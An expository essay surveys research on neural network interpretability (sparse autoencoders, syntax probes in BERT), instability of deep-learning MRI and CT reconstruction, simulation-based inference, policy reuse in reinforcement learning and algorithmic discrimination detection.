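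A plausible reason that features don't correspond to single units is that a network can represent more features than it has units. A layer of 512 units has at most 512 exactly perpendicular directions but many more that are almost perpendicular, the same property of high-dimensional spaces that makes overfitting benign in linear regression. If the network represents each feature as a direction, it can use these extra directions, though the features then interfere somewhat with one another and each unit takes part in many of them.

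Researchers have responded by widening the definition of a unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), it is any function that gives a single number for each input. This includes one filter, a direction across many neurons, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split a layer's activity into simpler parts. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder approximates the activity h as

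h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where the d's are learned directions, b is a constant vector and the f's are the strengths of the features. Training penalizes both the error of the approximation and the total of the f's, so that only a few features are active on any one input. Nobody has to list the concepts in advance. Someone still has to label each feature afterward, though, and the label needs the same kind of causal test as a label for a single filter.

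### Grammar from missing words

Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, looked for grammar in BERT, a language model from Google. BERT learns to predict words hidden from a large collection of text, using the words on either side, without labels showing which words are nouns or subjects. Most linguists had thought such models could learn statistics about neighboring words but little of scientific interest.

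But good predictions can depend on grammar. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. The next sentence is therefore more likely to describe the chef stocking up and going back to the restaurant than trying another store. Linguists can draw a sentence's grammatical structure as a parse tree, in which lines connect words that depend on each other. Here, a line connects "chef" to "was". The path from "store" to "was" is longer and runs through "chef", even though "store" and "was" are next to each other.

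BERT combines information from different words by means of attention heads. For each word, a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that word i gives to word j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ),

and the head's output for word i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The smaller version of BERT has 144 heads.

Four of the five authors had already studied these heads in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). For each word in a sentence, they found the word to which a head gave the most weight, then counted how often that second word stood in a particular grammatical relation to the first. They used newspaper sentences that people had labeled by hand. Their baseline always chose the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best.

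| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner (such as "the") and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Picking the best of 144 heads inflates these results a little, but not enough to explain a gap of 47 points for direct objects. Different heads do well on different relations, and none does well overall. Clark and colleagues did not claim that single heads capture the whole structure of a sentence. They trained a small classifier on all the heads together, with some information about the words themselves, and it found the governing word 77% of the time.

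One head also links mentions of the same person or thing, such as "she" and an earlier "Rachel". It identified a correct earlier mention 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a program of hand-written rules, according to the PNAS paper's figures as reproduced in *Neural Language Models and BERT*, a set of university course slides (O'Connor, 2023). In Clark and colleagues' version a year earlier, the head scored 65% and the rules 69%, so the two are probably about equally good.

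### The structural probe

Each attention head shows a piece of the grammar. To look for whole parse trees, Manning and colleagues used a probe from Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen property from a network's internal activity.

At each layer, BERT represents word i as a vector hᵢ, which has 1,024 numbers in the larger version. The structural probe is a matrix B, and the squared distance between two words is

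d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Gradient descent adjusts B on sentences with hand-drawn trees until the squared distance between each pair of words is as close as possible to the number of lines on the path between them in the tree. The same B has to work for every sentence. On a new sentence, a program computes all the distances and connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. In the example, "chef" and "was" should be about 1 apart, and "store" and "was" farther apart.

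Hewitt and Manning report only that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, but geometry suggests why. If each line in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them. Ordinary distances cannot match the step counts of a branching tree exactly.

The best layer of the larger BERT placed 82.5% of the lines correctly, and ELMo, an older language model, reached 77.0%. Joining each word to the next one gave 48.9%. A network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors gave 59.8%, about 23 points below BERT's best layer. A matrix that reduced the vectors to between 64 and 128 dimensions did as well as a full-sized one, so the trees seem to occupy a small part of the space.

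### Does a probe find grammar or learn it?

The probe trains on hand-annotated syntax trees, so it might learn grammar from them instead of finding it in BERT. Hewitt and Manning's baselines partly address this concern. The same probe got only 26.8% of the tree edges right when it used ELMo's word vectors from before the model had added any context, so it cannot learn to parse from just any input.

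Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a probe to predict it. They reasoned that because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

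With ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer mainly helped the probe memorize, which supports the choice of a linear map for the structural probe, although the linear probe also memorized a good deal.

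Not everyone accepts this test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorization is a normal part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words, and recommends more complex probes because simple ones may miss what a model has learned. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated the most selective was the least selective on this one, scoring 74.48% on random labels. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a model's vectors cannot contain information relevant to a random task. The vectors do contain each word's identity, which is all that a random label depends on. Control tasks are still useful for comparing probes of different sizes, but a low selectivity score does not prove that the answers came from the probe rather than the model.

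Another problem is that the meanings of words often reveal the grammar. Anyone who knows the words "chef", "cook" and "soup" can guess which is the subject. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the words in test sentences with invented ones that kept their grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The syntax trees stayed the same, but a probe related to Hewitt and Manning's scored an average of 15.4 points lower across three language models. With that probe, BERT still beat the strongest baseline by 20.4 points. With Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53%, and GPT-2 did worse than a baseline that joins neighboring words.

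Hall Maudslay and Cotterell leave open whether the models lack grammar, because the probes were trained only on ordinary sentences and the problem may lie in the probes. Still, the original scores probably overstate how much pure grammar the probes recover. The attention heads also mix grammar with meaning. *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* reports that, for four of the six relations it tested, BERT's supposedly grammatical heads gave more weight to the correct word in plausible sentences than in implausible ones.

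The Stanford NLP Group acknowledges that a probe reveals only whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract, so even a perfect probe would not show that BERT uses syntax trees. O'Connor's slides include a 2019 result of Allyson Ettinger's in which BERT's predictions did not change when the words were out of order or the subjects and objects were missing. BERT may encode some grammar that its predictions seldom depend on. Bau and colleagues have better evidence that a network uses what its units represent, because they changed the units and watched the output change.

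### How much of a current model this explains

The 82.5% figure is the proportion of lines in a tree that a probe recovered from BERT, which is tiny by today's standards. Such scores do not measure how much of a language model researchers understand, or how many of BERT's predictions depend on those trees.

The general finding that networks can learn linguistic structure without labels has held up well. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites studies that found categories of speech sounds, sentence structure and simple relations of meaning in self-supervised networks. But it says that nobody knows whether modern LLMs represent all of these according to a common principle, partly because the same internal activity carries every kind of structure at once, and partly because researchers have rarely measured how these representations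 develop during training.

Simon and colleagues disagree that networks are opaque. They think the obstacle is complexity, since researchers can record every weight and every unit's activity. The disagreement is partly about words, because recording a mixture of features does not separate them. Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, will become the "biology" of deep learning, and that their own mathematical theory will become its physics.

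Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often contain internal models that capture real regularities and predict reliably, but that this understanding is "fractured". It consists of many fragments that each work locally, and the network's variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. If so, methods that start from a human list of concepts will miss much of what a network has learned. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, but they still assume that the network's activity divides into separate features.

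Freeborn does not extend this conclusion to LLMs. People often confuse the question of whether an LLM has learned how language works with the question of whether that gives it any understanding of the world. Manning and colleagues' trees are evidence only on the first question.

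## Unstable medical images, and uses in science, planning and law

A change too small to see in a photo of a ski resort made Bau and colleagues' classifier label the scene as a bedroom. In a network that produces medical images, a similar change to the input could add a false structure to a patient's scan or remove a real one.

### Rebuilding an image from incomplete measurements

An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the wave patterns, or spatial frequencies, that add up to an image, and a computer turns these measurements into a picture. Measuring every frequency takes too long for most patients, so scanners skip many frequencies. CT scanners can take X-rays from fewer angles to reduce the radiation dose.

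If x is the image, written as a list of N pixel values, and the matrix A describes the scan, the measurements are

y = Ax + e,

where e is noise and y has fewer than N entries. Many different images fit the same measurements, because adding anything that A maps to zero leaves y unchanged. To choose among them, a method needs some assumption about what images look like. Compressed sensing, the leading approach before deep learning, assumes that a small number of wavelets (short, localized wave patterns) can describe the image. A common version finds the image that minimizes

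½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖Wx‖₁,

where Wx lists the strengths of the wavelets. The first term keeps the image consistent with the measurements, the second favors images that need few wavelets, and λ sets the balance between them.

A network instead learns its assumption from past scans. Usually, a simple formula first turns the measurements into a poor image, and the network learns to turn poor images into good ones.

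### The stability test

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, designed a test with three parts. The first looks for a tiny disturbance r that changes the network's output as much as possible. If f is the network, a computer searches for the r that maximizes

½‖f(A(x + r)) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖².

The second term keeps r small. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone.

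For the second part, the researchers added small but clearly visible details to an image, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they still appeared in the reconstruction. These stood in for features such as a small tumor. The third part changed the number of measurements. More measurements should give a better image, and with older methods they typically do.

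The researchers tested six networks. In the table, a dash means that the article's main text describes no result.

| Network | Scan and training images | Tiny disturbance | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, brains | Severe artifacts | Kept | Cannot use them |
| Deep MRI | MRI, hearts | Severe artifacts | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI, knees | Severe artifacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
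| DAGAN | MRI, brains | — | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, medical scans | Clear artifacts | — | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, drawings of ellipses | — | Lost | Much worse image |

With Deep MRI, the smallest disturbance was arguably the most dangerous, because it was invisible and produced a false structure that looked real. The largest distorted the image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain image faded and then disappeared as the disturbance grew. The damage looked like ordinary scanner noise, so a doctor might not have suspected that the network caused it.

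Ell 50's loss of detail is less surprising, since it was trained only on ellipses. Deep MRI preserved symbols that were not in its training data, so networks do not always lose unfamiliar details. The third failure is mainly a practical problem. Some Philips scanners let the operator choose how much to measure for each scan, so a hospital might need a separate network for every setting.

It is much less clear how often such disturbances occur in practice. The preprint *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) says that the artifacts "may or may not be rare events". The published paper says they are "not necessarily rare", because an artifact remained after the researchers added random noise a quarter as large as the original disturbance. Harmful disturbances therefore seem to fill a region around the one the search found, so their probability is above zero. But an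 image has tens of thousands of dimensions or more, and in a space that large, the chance of landing in that region could still be negligible.

### Are older methods any safer?

Antun and colleagues ran the same disturbed scans through compressed sensing, which still produced good images. They took this as evidence that the instability came from the networks, since another method could solve the same problem stably. But they had designed each disturbance to make a network fail and had not looked for one that would make compressed sensing fail.

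Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimization, an older method that favors images made of flat patches. They searched for the worst disturbance for each method separately. In every setting, including real knee scans, they found networks at least as robust as the older method.

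They suggested that the networks in the earlier study were unstable partly because their developers had trained them on data without added noise. When they trained one of their own networks without added noise, its error rose sharply once the disturbance reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. Adding random noise during training prevented this. But the explanation does not fit AUTOMAP, because Antun and colleagues report that its training data included added noise.

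Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, showed how the two sets of results could both be right. Using ten knee images, they found that a disturbance designed for a network did little harm to compressed sensing, while one designed for compressed sensing seriously harmed that method but had little effect on the network. They did not rank the methods by stability because the search for disturbances does not always find the worst one. They also found that networks recovered small signs of disease better than compressed sensing, which suggests that networks in general are not especially prone to losing small details.

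### Accuracy against stability

Antun and three colleagues had meanwhile developed a theory of the problem in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). The kernel is the set of changes to an image that the scanner cannot detect. Suppose two images x and x′ look different but give nearly the same measurements, Ax and Ax′, and a method reconstructs each image to within ε. Changing the measurements by ‖A(x − x′)‖ must then change the output by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε. If the images are 10 units apart, their measurements are 0.1 apart and ε is 1, the output changes at least 80 times as much as the measurements.

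This holds for any method, whether or not it uses a neural network. To be more stable, a method has to reconstruct at least one of the two images less accurately.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen then asked, in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, why training produces unstable networks even when stable and accurate ones exist. They proved that for some well-behaved problems, an accurate network exists but no algorithm can reliably find it. For any K above 2, they constructed problems in which no algorithm can reliably find a network correct to K digits. Finding one correct to K − 1 digits is possible but can require arbitrarily many training examples, while finding one correct to K − 2 digits requires only one example.

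The difficulty is that computers work with approximate numbers. For example, the problem of minimizing |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + ax₂ = 1 has the solution (1, 0) if a is slightly below 1, and a solution close to (0, 1) if a is slightly above 1. An algorithm that reads a to a finite number of digits cannot always determine which case applies.

Hansen said in the University of Cambridge's *AI techniques in medical imaging may lead to incorrect diagnoses* that only mathematics could reveal such limits, just as trial and error would never have taught alchemists that they could not make gold. But the theorem is about specially constructed problems and does not show that the six tested networks were unstable for this reason.

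Colbrook and colleagues also gave conditions under which an algorithm can build a stable and accurate network. A few wavelets must be enough to represent the image, and the scan must give clearly different measurements for clearly different images of this kind. Their networks, called FIRENETs, then have errors roughly proportional to the noise. The layers of a FIRENET carry out the steps of an optimization method from compressed sensing, so its guarantee depends on much the same assumption as that older approach.

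They replied to Genzel and colleagues by training a network on noisy data. The network did become stable, but it also erased a detail of a kind missing from its training images.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, again found networks unstable. They searched for tiny disturbances that would make a false white line appear in brain and knee scans. On a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, the disturbed and original brain inputs scored 1.00, but the images that a U-Net, a common type of network, made from them scored only 0.68 on average. VarNet, a more advanced network, scored 0.98.

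Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such errors, but this goes beyond their evidence, because they optimized each disturbance in 150 steps. They also did not run the same attack on an older method. They write that most studies find the older methods more stable, but that there is no consensus among researchers.

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, including Hansen from the original paper, attribute more of the problem to the incomplete measurements. They prove that any method will sometimes add small false details if it is too stable, or if it matches the measurements and gives answers that vary too little. They also give a way to estimate how large such errors could be for a particular scan without knowing the true image.

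A clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI product, found that image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated scans, but 84.8% had artifacts that were absent from the standard scans. Some of these artifacts looked like signs of disease. The accelerated and standard scans differed in speed as well as in the use of the network, so these figures do not show how much the network contributed to the artifacts.

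Doctors have adopted these methods because faster scans are valuable. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes impressive gains in speed and quality but warns that false or missing features become more likely as scanners take fewer measurements. A clinical review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, advises similar caution with both deep learning and conventional ways of speeding up scans. This caution seems right because experiments since 2020 have weakened the claim that older methods are immune but have not shown that networks in clinical use are safe.

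### Fitting simulations to data

Scientists face another kind of inverse problem when they fit a simulation to data. An epidemiologist can simulate an outbreak for any assumed infection rate but needs to infer the rate from the recorded cases. The usual statistical tool is the likelihood p(x|θ), the probability of the data x if the parameters are θ. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2020) reviews methods for inferring the parameters when scientists cannot calculate the likelihood.

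A simulator makes many random choices that do not appear in its output, such as who met whom on a given day. If z stands for all these hidden choices, then

p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x, z|θ) dz.

The integral covers every hidden history that could have led to the data. A simulator that makes only 1,000 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰¹ possible histories. An older solution is to run the simulator with many parameter values and keep those whose output resembles the data. But with detailed data, almost no run matches closely enough, so scientists have to reduce the data to a few summary numbers and may lose information.

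A classifier can avoid this. Scientists run the simulator equally often with two parameter values, θ₀ and θ₁, and train a network to tell which value produced each output. A perfect classifier would give the probability

s(x) = p(x|θ₁) / (p(x|θ₀) + p(x|θ₁)),

so s/(1 − s) is the likelihood ratio p(x|θ₁)/p(x|θ₀). If s is 0.8, the data are four times as likely under θ₁ as under θ₀. The network never needs to calculate either likelihood. If it also takes the parameters as an input, one network can cover a whole range of values and analyze new data almost immediately.

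Errors in real classifiers can make the results look too certain. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022), including Louppe, tested this in *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*. They repeatedly chose parameters, simulated data from them and checked how often the inferred range contained the true values. A 95% range should contain them 95% of the time. Every method they tested, including the older ones, could produce ranges that were too narrow. Averaging several networks helped but did not guarantee reliable ranges. This check assumes that the simulator is accurate, so it cannot detect errors from a poor model of the real world.

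### Reusing old solutions on a new task

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and it often needs a huge amount of experience for each new task. In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) reduce the experience needed by reusing policies (rules that select an action in every situation) from earlier tasks.

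They describe each event by a list of features φ, such as whether the agent has just picked up a red or a blue object. A task gives each feature a weight, and the reward is w · φ. For each old policy π, the agent learns ψ(s, a), the total of each feature it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows π from then on. Later events count for less. The value of doing this in any new task is

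Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a).

The agent can therefore evaluate its old policies on a new task without trying them out again. In each situation, it takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies.

Suppose an agent can go left and follow a policy that collects three red objects and one blue, or go right and follow another that collects two red and four blue. If every object is worth one point, the agent should go right, for six points instead of four. If red objects are worth one point and blue objects minus one, it should go left, for two points instead of minus two.

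When the estimates of ψ are exact, the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as any of the old policies. It can do better than all of them because it chooses again at every step. It may miss the best solution, since it rates each action only by what would follow under an old policy.

Barreto and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two kinds of object. The agent already knew how to collect each kind and now had to collect one while avoiding the other. It had to learn only the weights w, which it could do by linear regression, and it needed far less experience than a standard method that started from scratch. The comparison leaves out the agent's experience from the earlier tasks, so the approach is useful mainly when an agent faces many related tasks.

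### Detecting discrimination

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that algorithms could make discrimination easier to find. An employer who rejects a job applicant may hide the real reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with only the applicant's race changed. Investigators can rerun an algorithm this way as often as they like, without understanding a network's internal units.

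People who build an algorithm must also specify some things that a manager can leave vague, namely what outcome to predict, which information to use and which past cases to learn from. An investigator can examine each of these choices, change it and retrain the algorithm.

Obermeyer and colleagues, including Mullainathan, had shown in 2019 how useful this can be when they studied an algorithm that helped decide which US patients would get extra care. The algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have revealed any bias. But its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the resulting bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

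The researchers could discover this only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. Kleinberg and colleagues want organizations to keep the training data, the stated objective and the finished algorithm. Regulators and courts would also need legal power to examine and test these, with safeguards for privacy and trade secrets.

The main objection is that outsiders rarely have such access, and companies have good reasons to resist giving it. Without that access, an algorithm can repeat a biased decision thousands of times while appearing neutral. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms, as organizations now use them, can increase the risk of discrimination, and their case depends on changes in the law.

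Their argument is also harder to apply when an employer asks a general-purpose language model to rank applicants. An investigator can still change the names on applications and compare the rankings. But the model's developer did not train it for hiring, so there may be no hiring objective or record of past hiring decisions to examine.
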